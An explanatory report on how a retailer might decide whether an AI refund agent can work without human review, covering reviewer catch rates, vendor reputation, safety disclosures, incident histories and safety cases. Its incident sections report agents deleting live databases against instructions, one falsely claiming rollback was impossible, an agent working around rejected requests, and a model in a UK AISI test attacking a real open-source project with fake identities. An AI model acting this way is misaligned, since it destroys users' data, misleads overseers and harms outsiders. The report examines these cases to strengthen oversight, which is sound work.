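The developers rarely monitored agents during the work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. When they spotted a problem partway through, some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it. They talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, when they relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The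 last shortcut is the most worrying, because it reduces checking where reviewers are least able to spot a mistake.

The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch. In the later survey by Salerno and colleagues, where respondents could choose both answers, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. So developers do seem to intervene, but it is unclear how many would notice a rare and serious failure in time.

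The argument is even weaker for refunds. A programmer can often undo an agent's changes or test them before release, but the refund agent pays within seconds. Without a hold on payments, a clerk watching its log sees a mistake only after the money has gone.

### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose the retailer adds 100 invented fraudulent claims to the clerk's queue over three months, and its payment software discards any that the clerk approves. If the clerk rejects 60, the catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. A pilot of 4,500 clean refunds would then support a failure rate between 1 in 750 and 1 in 1,035.

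The planted claims have to be as hard to spot as real frauds, or the retailer will overestimate the catch rate. Planting a hundred among 30,000 claims also adds 1 fraud per 300, five times as many as the agent would let through at its threshold, and a clerk who sees more frauds may stay more alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the planting continues, so the retailer has good reason to continue it.

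Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. The retailer can reduce this risk by telling clerks that it plants errors and revealing each one right after the clerk rules on it. Clerks then don't blame the agent for the planted errors, and they get some practice at recognizing fraud. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed planted error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

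Second reviews measure how often reviewers catch real failures, but they need many failures to give a precise estimate. Suppose two clerks separately read the same 10,000 drafts from the agent that fails once in 600 refunds. Each finds 10 serious failures, and six are the same. Each clerk therefore caught six of the ten that the other found, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The total number of failures is probably about 10 × 10 / 6, or 17, so together the clerks missed around three. With so few failures, a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83% would fit the result. The 60% estimate is also too high if the same convincing photographs fool both clerks.

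Rereading a random sample of approved drafts takes less work but is nearly useless for rare failures. If the first clerk catches 60% of them, a sample of 500 approved drafts has a 28% chance of containing at least one the clerk missed. Rereading works better for ordinary errors, such as forgotten postage, which are common enough to count, and a clerk who misses most of those is probably not reading closely.

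The retailer can also look for indirect signs. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are very easy to collect, but they don't give a catch rate. Tracking them is also a form of workplace surveillance, and a clerk who knows that the retailer times each review can leave a draft open without reading it.

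Whichever method the retailer uses, it should also count wrongly rejected refunds, since a clerk who rejects every refund will catch all the bad ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the same point about approval screens that reduce unsafe approvals by encouraging people to reject everything. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed every action also refused about 6% of the necessary ones. At that rate, the retailer would wrongly refuse refunds to about 600 honest customers a month.

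A rejection should also count as a catch only if it prevents the harm. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. If the refund agent responds to a rejected payment by issuing store credit for the same amount, the clerk's rejection has not prevented the harm.

If the catch rate is low, the retailer has a reason to improve the review before removing it. In tests of approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* found that simply showing reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. The retailer could show the clerk the carrier's record and the customer's earlier claims beside each draft. Sending the clerk fewer drafts would also allow more attention for each.

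Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. The clerk could likewise decide 20 claims a day without seeing the agent's draft. That would take more time than approving 20 drafts, but it would keep the clerk in practice, and the retailer could compare those decisions with the agent's.

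## Vendor reputation and what buyers can learn from vendors

Buyers use a vendor's reputation, which is evidence about the seller, in place of evidence about the product. For example, the retailer might buy its refund agent from a well-known software company without seeing the agent's failure rate. This can be reasonable, because a vendor with hundreds of customers has seen its agent handle far more refunds than one retailer's pilot could include, and some of those customers would probably have left if the agent were bad.

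The shortcut works when four conditions hold:

1. Buyers purchase repeatedly, so a vendor that disappoints them loses future sales.
2. Buyers can see how good the product is once they have it.
3. Buyers tell each other what they found.
4. The vendor would lose more from a bad reputation than it saves by selling a bad product.

### How well agents meet the four conditions

The market for agents meets the first condition fairly well, because companies usually rent software and must regularly decide whether to renew. In G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report*, seven in ten software buyers said the pace of AI was pushing them toward shorter contracts, which give them more chances to leave. G2 Digital Markets' *State of Software Buying in 2026* found that 44% of buyers who had experienced both disruption and regret will switch to another vendor's product. But almost all the agents in the index by Staufer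 and colleagues run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a retailer that changes vendors may get the same model with the same faults.

The second condition is the weakest. A retailer can quickly see whether an agent is fast and polite, but serious failures are rare, and fraud often comes to light weeks later. Buyers' general opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can work alone. In G2's *A Leap of Trust* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 software buyers, 83% were satisfied with their agents' performance, yet 63% said the agents needed more human oversight than expected. Gartner (2025) found less satisfaction among marketing technology leaders, 45% of whom said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. G2's respondents also reported incidents such as data leaks over the past year, more than a quarter of them major. But that share doesn't show how often agents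 fail seriously, because it leaves out the tasks they completed without incident.

Software buyers read an average of 12 reviews per product, according to Gartner's *2026 Software Review Trends*. But if an agent had seriously harmed one customer in ten, there would be a 28% chance that none of 12 randomly chosen customers was among them. Even if reviewers noticed and reported all serious harm, at 95% confidence 12 reviews that mention none would rule out only agents that harm more than about 22% of their customers.

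Larger groups of buyers could learn much more. A single retailer would need 250 years of records to rule out an agent that exposes customers' bank details in one month out of 1,000. If 250 retailers used the same agent in the same way and pooled their records, they would need only one year. This is the best argument for relying on a vendor's record, since no pilot can provide the same evidence. Pooling works only if the retailers report their failures, and a company that has exposed its customers' data has good reason not to.

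The fourth condition depends on the two before it. Suppose the vendor has 250 customers who each pay $30,000 a month, or $90 million a year. If a widely reported disaster drives away a fifth of them, the vendor loses $18 million a year. If only the affected retailer finds out and leaves, the vendor loses $360,000 a year.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what happens when buyers can't see quality. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. Suppose cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth its quality to the seller and 1.5 times that to the buyer. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p, so the average quality on sale is p/2. The average car on sale is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so buyers won't pay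 p. No cars sell, even though every car is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

The same thing could happen with refund agents. Suppose half the vendors sell a good agent, which fails seriously once in 10,000 refunds, and half sell a bad one, which fails once in 500. Doing the work by hand would cost the retailer $65,000 a month. A good agent can work alone and costs the retailer $5,000 a month in serious failures, so it is worth a fee of up to $60,000. A bad agent needs the clerk to review its work. The reviews cost $20,000 a month and the failures that the clerk misses cost another $40,000, so the agent is worth a fee of only $5,000.

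If the retailer can't tell a good agent from a bad one, its cheapest option is to keep the clerk whichever it buys. Reviews and losses then cost an average of $41,000 a month, and the retailer will pay at most $24,000 for the agent. A vendor that needs $30,000 a month to supply a good agent leaves the market, though the retailer would have paid twice that for an agent it knew was good. Good vendors stay only if they make up at least about two-thirds of the market.

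A pilot largely solves the lemons problem when failures are this common. Even if the clerk catches only 60% of serious failures, the bad agent has less than a 1% chance of getting through 4,500 refunds without the clerk recording one. Many companies test before they commit. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, based on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, reports that over 60% buy some form of trial, and that only about a third planned to move to the full version from the same provider. The lemons problem remains for failures too rare for a pilot to find.

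Akerlof also argued that dishonest sellers do harm beyond what they take from buyers, because they drive honest sellers out of business. "Agent washing", the practice of selling chatbots and other simple tools as agents, shows signs of this. Gartner estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 84% of enterprise leaders had come across such products, and that 29% had more difficulty getting a budget for genuine agents as a result. ChapsVision sells AI software, so it gains from casting doubt on rivals. Mislabeled chatbots are also fairly easy to spot, because they can't pay a refund, so a much better example of a lemon is an agent that pays 499 refunds correctly and sends the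 next one to a fraudster.

### What a published score is worth

Vendors can reduce the problem by publishing test results, but a bad agent may also have good scores. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 330 people. Each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand any of them to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct.

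People who had no information about the systems learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct decisions out of ten for people who saw scores |
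|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The same score is much weaker evidence of quality when many of the agents on the market are bad, so a buyer needs some idea of how common bad agents are before relying on a vendor's results. The experiment didn't test reputation, because the systems changed after every decision and none could build up a record. The participants also had only about ten cents at stake per decision, and a company choosing an agent would presumably take more care.

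### What buyers say they weigh

Jitterbit, which sells software for connecting business systems, commissioned a survey of 1,501 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Brazil for its *2026 AI Automation Benchmark Report*. Respondents chose up to three criteria that most influence their final decision on an AI tool.

| Criterion | All respondents | Large enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| AI accountability | 47.3% | 53.3% |
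| Speed of implementation | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| Vendor reputation or an existing relationship | 37.7% | 48.9% |
| Total cost | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| Ready-made integration | 36.0% | 36.7% |

Reputation seems to matter more to large companies, but only 90 respondents worked for one, so the true share among large companies could be from about 39% to 59%. The survey also combines reputation with existing relationships, which are better evidence because the buyer has used the vendor's products. "AI accountability" is even broader, covering security, audit trails and guardrails, and few managers would want to say it doesn't matter to them. Jitterbit also advertises its own certificate for accountable AI a few pages after this result.

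Larger and less specialized surveys suggest that buyers prefer evidence from people who have used a product. Forrester found that buyers check information from AI tools with peers, product experts and industry analysts. Demand Gen Report's *TrustRadius* describes a survey in which product demos, free trials, prior experience and user reviews were among the most influential resources for choosing a vendor. *AI Adoption in Software Market* (Jain, 2026) reports that successful buyers used experts and review sites more than disappointed ones did. That survey had 3,385 respondents, but the company behind it ran review sites and used the result to encourage vendors to appear on them.

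None of these surveys shows how many buyers ask for a measured rate of serious failure. Jitterbit's survey didn't offer it as an option. Verdantix's *Buyers Need To Ask Harder Questions About AI Agent Platforms* (2026) also omits it from the five areas it tells buyers to ask about: technical depth, data management, governance, pricing and vendor support.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

A buyer who did ask would find little public information. Staufer and colleagues searched for what developers had published about 30 widely used agents and recorded it in 45 fields per agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists the eight safety fields as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields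 were empty.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The refund agent would be an enterprise agent, the type with the most gaps. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents have no third-party testing information. Only four agents have their own system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a system and what it found. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also make the underlying model. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

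A developer may have done testing even if a field in its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests of their own, and a vendor may show its results to customers in private. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it may not represent products made only for refunds.

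When most vendors publish no safety results, a vendor's silence is only weak evidence that its agent is bad. Suppose half of all agents are good, and vendors publish results for 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An agent with published results then has an 86% chance of being good, and one without them still has a 42% chance. In theory, silence should be stronger evidence, because good vendors should publish if doing so is cheap and others can check the results, which leaves only bad vendors silent. Erlei and colleagues point out that this often fails in practice because sellers choose what to reveal.

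The index covers information available up to December 31, 2025. Developers have disclosed more since then, including Anthropic's test of how often people reject dangerous commands from Claude Code. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses an independent panel to grade AI companies, but a company's grade is not a test of a particular agent. Disclosure about models may be getting worse. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. An average can fall when less open companies are added, so the drop doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

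### Why a model maker's reputation doesn't transfer

Many vendors rely on the reputation of the company that made their model. But an agent's behavior also depends on the vendor that built it, the retailer that configured it and the outside tools it uses. If a carrier's tracking system wrongly listed a parcel as lost, for example, the agent would pay a refund it shouldn't, however good the model is.

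HubSpot's Breeze agents show how companies share control of an agent. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot provides the software around them, and each customer makes its own agents by filling in templates. By default, agents need the customer's approval to act, but those that start automatically can act without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers false assurance.

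*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's work, affect safety. It tested six models, with and without scaffolds, on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three kinds of scaffold lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

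Some of this is a measurement problem. The third scaffold often removed the answer choices from multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that changing the question format could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The models also answered questions rather than taking actions, so the study doesn't show how a refund agent would behave. Still, it shows that a model's safety score may not hold for an agent built on it. But two of the three scaffolds made little difference on average, so a model maker's reputation is some evidence about the agent, though not enough to justify removing the clerk.

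### What a large vendor can offer

The case for choosing a well-known vendor is stronger when the vendor also makes the agent. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. More disclosure doesn't prove that an agent is safer, and large companies can afford more staff to write reports. But disclosure gives the retailer specific claims to check in its own pilot.

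A large vendor can also back its claims with a contract. Akerlof noted that guarantees move risk from the buyer to the seller. They can also help a buyer tell good agents from bad ones, because a vendor that knows its agent is bad can't afford to offer a strong guarantee. If the vendor promises to pay $5,000 for every serious failure beyond the 6.7 a month that the retailer's threshold allows, a good agent, which fails about once a month, would almost never trigger a payment. A bad agent, which fails about 20 times a month, would cost its vendor about $67,000 a month, more than the retailer would pay for even the best agent.

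Guarantees like this may be hard to get. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) notes that public bodies often lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems or negotiate with large technology companies, which cite trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. A mid-sized retailer may have the same trouble. The buyer and vendor would also have to agree on how to define a serious failure and who counts the failures. A small vendor might accept terms that are better for the buyer but be unable to pay after a $10 million data exposure.

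Even without a guarantee, the retailer can ask the vendor how often the agent fails seriously, how many cases that figure is based on, and how reviewers found the failures. The answers should cover the tools and permissions the retailer plans to use. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the retailer can test the new version before using it.

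## Incident histories

Incident histories, like vendors' stated failure rates, cover only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. A retailer that relies on an incident history also needs to know who decided what went into it.

### Who keeps the records

| Record | Who decides what enters | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's log | The retailer's own staff | Includes the number of tasks and the money lost | Other companies' failures, and any the staff don't notice |
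| Vendor's log | The vendor | Covers many customers and shows what the agent did | Outcomes that appear later, such as a disputed payment |
| Press reports | Someone willing to talk, then an editor | Warn other buyers within days | Dull failures, and facts that emerge after the first story |
| Public databases | Editors or software, often working from press reports | Let a buyer search across vendors | Whatever the press missed or got wrong |

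A vendor can search its logs for incidents that outsiders could not find. Anthropic did this after four incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic scanned a group of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic chose what to search for and used its own model to review the results.

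Public databases are easier to consult and less reliable. The AI Incident Database reproduces a press article that dates one deletion to Friday, April 25, 2026, but that Friday was April 24. The wrong date does little harm, but OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) contains a more serious error. This entry in an incident monitor, which labels its summary as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss". The user got the data back, so a buyer counting irreversible losses would include one that didn't happen.

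### Counts without task numbers

Suppose a large vendor's agents have 12 recorded incidents in 60 million completed tasks, and a small vendor's agents have one in one million. The small vendor's rate is 1 incident per million tasks, five times the large vendor's rate of 0.2, even though the large vendor has twelve times as many incidents.

The small vendor may have been unlucky. An agent with a true rate of 0.2 incidents per million tasks has an 18% chance of at least one incident in a million tasks. Even if the small vendor had had no incidents, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 per million, 15 times the large vendor's rate.

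Under-reporting can reverse the ranking. If the small vendor records everything and the large vendor's customers report one incident in ten, the large vendor's true rate is 2 per million, twice the small vendor's. The ranking reverses if those customers report fewer than one in five. The tasks also have to be comparable. If 99% of the 60 million tasks were only lookups, only 600,000 could have done damage, and 12 incidents come to 20 per million of those tasks.

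For the retailer, the biggest problem is that public records leave out nearly all the failures it cares about. A refund agent that fails seriously once in 1,500 refunds would do so 40,000 times in 60 million. A $5,000 fraud isn't newsworthy, so possibly none of these failures would reach a database. A short public record is therefore very weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below the retailer's threshold.

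Many companies' own logs also leave out near misses. At the threshold, the clerk stops about four serious failures a month. If the retailer logs only the failures that lost it money, it will record 2.7 incidents a month with the clerk and 6.7 without, even though the agent is the same. The retailer can learn about the agent's failures from the rejected drafts without losing money, so it should record each one with the reason for its rejection.

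### Replit, July 2025

When an agent causes an incident, it is usually more useful for a deployer to know what the agent was able to do than what it did, because the deployer can change what an agent is able to do. Press coverage tends to describe what the agent did.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. SaaStr published the user's side of what followed. Lemkin declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent then saw empty results from a database query and ran commands that deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

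Replit's design made the deletion possible. At the time, its apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin hadn't realized this. Replit also had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the eleven warnings could work only if the model followed them.

The most quoted detail is the agent's own explanation. SFist (2025) described screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

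### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatch in its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It looked for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

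Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions ruled out destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. So the model clearly failed. But several other things had to be true for that failure to cost PocketOS its database:

- The token, which Crane had created only to manage web domains, could also delete volumes.
- It was in a file that the agent could read.
- Railway's interface for programs carried out deletions at once, with no confirmation and no way to undo them. The same deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours.
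- The deletion also removed the backups from view.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's account, which differs from Crane's. Crane wrote that the most recent recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the whole database from separate disaster backups it keeps off site. The lasting harm was a Saturday on which rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, not the loss of three months of data that Crane's post alone would suggest.

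They also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replied that some tokens are limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where they can be used, but none is restricted to one kind of operation, apart from those in a system meant for outside apps. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete the live volume.

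Crane and Railway agree on the main sequence of events: the agent found a token and sent the command, and the data vanished immediately. Each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone.

An earlier case on Railway's help forum makes the permissions look even more important. On April 13, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a storage conflict used the same command and deleted the wrong volume, which held the live data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

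### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources said that the production company had let an agent into the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about the claims of AI involvement.

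TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that a backup had failed. No AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

The best reading for now is that this wasn't an agent incident. A named executive gave TV4's explanation after an investigation, while the AI story relied on anonymous sources on the first day. However, TV4 is an interested party, and the deletion happened on another company's server.

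Some articles still blamed AI after the correction. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, put TV4's explanation of human error under the headline but then wrote that an AI agent had wiped the season. Prada also wrote that an agent running Claude had earlier destroyed a company by deleting its code. That seems to be PocketOS, which lost a database, not code, and recovered it. Utley's (2026) October 16 headline, *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, still named AI as the reported cause. An incident database that collects press articles could easily end up with several sources for an AI incident that probably never happened.

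The retailer can still learn from it that a failed backup turns one mistaken deletion into weeks of lost work, whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### An incident that both sides investigated

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much better record of an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access turned on and the filters against cyber misuse turned off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) calls these conditions deliberately permissive. Some agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

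The institute reported how many times it ran the test, a figure that none of the press stories above could give for Replit or Cursor. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's statement that 10 of 122 runs across several models included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. There were 19 such actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

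Models broke out of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but that average covers seven models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions account for at most two of those 10 runs, so at least eight were Mythos 5's. If the institute split the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 broke out in roughly half of its runs. A buyer should ask for the rate of the model it plans to use.

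The institute and Anthropic both followed up in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute reported that no harm had resulted and described replays of the scenario. The attack rate didn't fall when the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Both findings weaken the excuse that the model thought its target was part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

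This shows that a model can state that an action is harmful and take it anyway, so an agent's correct answers about the refund policy are weak evidence that it will follow the policy. It doesn't give the retailer a failure rate for refunds. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) notes that the tested configurations weren't commercially available, and a refund agent has no reason to attack anyone's software.

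### Incidents with models that vendors have replaced

By December 2026, Anthropic had released several models stronger than the one that deleted PocketOS's database. A vendor may fairly say that a buyer can learn little about its current model from an old incident. Stronger models fail less often on most tasks, and a buyer who counted every incident since 2025 would mostly be measuring products that are no longer sold.

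An incident's evidence about the model's behavior loses value with each new version, but its evidence about permissions stays useful until someone changes them. A much better model could still repeat the PocketOS incident, though less often, if it had a token that can delete everything and an interface that deletes immediately. With a 48-hour delay on deletions, even the old model would have caused a much smaller problem. The retailer should first check whether its own agent has the same access as the agent in an old incident, and only then ask which model was involved.

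### Do incidents change decisions?

In the two confirmed cases, the companies that controlled the agent's access changed it within days. SaaStr's account says Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live data within 72 hours. Replit's current documentation says the agent can see live data only through a read-only copy for most apps. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the agent's deletion of a live database as the reason.

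These changes removed an ability from the agent or made its actions reversible. Deployers should hope for this kind of response because it doesn't depend on the next model being more careful. There is less evidence that customers' trust in agents fell. SFist reports that Lemkin kept using Replit after the incident, which may have been reasonable given the new separation of databases.

Publicity seems to matter a great deal in whether an incident leads to a fix. The customer who lost live data on April 13 had used the same command as the agent and was referred to the documentation. After Crane's post spread, Railway changed the command within about a week. Railway may have had other reasons, such as the growing number of agents on its platform, but the comparison suggests that a dangerous permission can stay in place after an incident until a more widely publicized one occurs.

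Amazon is a less clear case. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that after a series of outages, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. If both accounts are accurate, Amazon was responding more to the harm AI-assisted changes might cause than to any they had already caused. Sign-off is also a weaker response than Replit's or Railway's because it relies on a human check, and a senior engineer with a long queue of changes can get as tired as the refund clerk.

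All these examples come from companies whose incidents became public. Nobody knows how many others quietly tightened an agent's permissions, or had a serious failure and changed nothing.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a way to learn from incidents that might otherwise go unnoticed. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, generally won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

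The system works because pilots gain something by reporting and the organization that receives the reports can't punish them. Companies that run agents have neither that incentive nor that protection today. If the retailer reports that its agent nearly paid 200 fraudulent claims, it may alarm its customers, annoy its vendor and create evidence for a lawsuit. An equivalent for agents would need an operator that neither sells agents nor regulates them, and a promise from regulators and vendors not to use a report against the company that filed it. The promise would need exceptions, as it has in aviation, so that a company couldn't escape the consequences of a reckless deployment by reporting it.

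Each report would have to include the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, what the agent tried to do, and what stopped it. This is easier than in aviation in one way, because an agent's log records its actions more precisely than a pilot remembers a flight. But the log may also contain customers' names and payment details, which somebody would have to remove. The deployer also has to notice the near miss, and a clerk who rejects a bad draft may soon forget it, unlike a pilot who almost hits another aircraft. Software could file a report whenever a reviewer rejects a high-value action or staff reverse one.

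Such a system might catch reports like the forum post of April 13, which described a command that deletes a live database immediately and a customer who had just used it on the wrong one. If an independent body had passed that on to hosting companies and their customers, some of them might have checked their tokens before an agent found a token.

Even with a good reporting system, the retailer wouldn't know how often agents fail. NASA warns that because its reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how common a problem is. Reports may rise because danger has increased or because people are more willing to report problems. Calculating failure rates would also require vendors to publish how many tasks their agents completed, broken down by what the agents had permission to do.

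## Assurance cases: arguing that an agent is safe enough

After a retailer has piloted its refund agent, measured how often its clerk catches the agent's mistakes, questioned the vendor and read about past incidents, it still has to decide whether the evidence is enough. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case.

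Assurance cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, rail and aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional version. Engineers design the system to an exact specification, analyze how each part could fail, and argue from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole.

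### Claims, context, arguments, evidence and defeaters

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The agent never pays more than $200 without approval |
| Context | The system, task, period and definitions that the claim covers | This model version, with these tools, until March 31 |
| Argument | The reason the evidence supports the claim | Every payment goes through the same software, so a limit there applies to all of them |
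| Evidence | Facts that people can check | The results of 500 attempts to make the agent pay more than $200 |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence | The agent can also issue gift cards, which don't go through that software |

Context is the easiest part to neglect. Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers report that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell which employees would use the model or how long the claim was meant to hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, treats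 every claim of trustworthiness as limited to one configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence, and a claim about a refund agent needs the same limits.

### A case for the refund agent

Suppose 8,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds are for $200 or less. The retailer's top claim is that the agent may issue these refunds without approval, and that fewer than 1 in 1,500 will be serious failures. The context includes the model version, instructions and tools, and the claim's expiry after three months.

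The retailer also needs to justify the figure of 1 in 1,500, which is based on a serious failure costing $5,000, including a $1,000 refund. If the limit caps the refund at $200 and the other costs stay the same, a failure costs at most $4,200 and the threshold becomes 1 in 1,260. The retailer can keep the stricter figure, but it should write down why.

Four sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
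|---|---|---|
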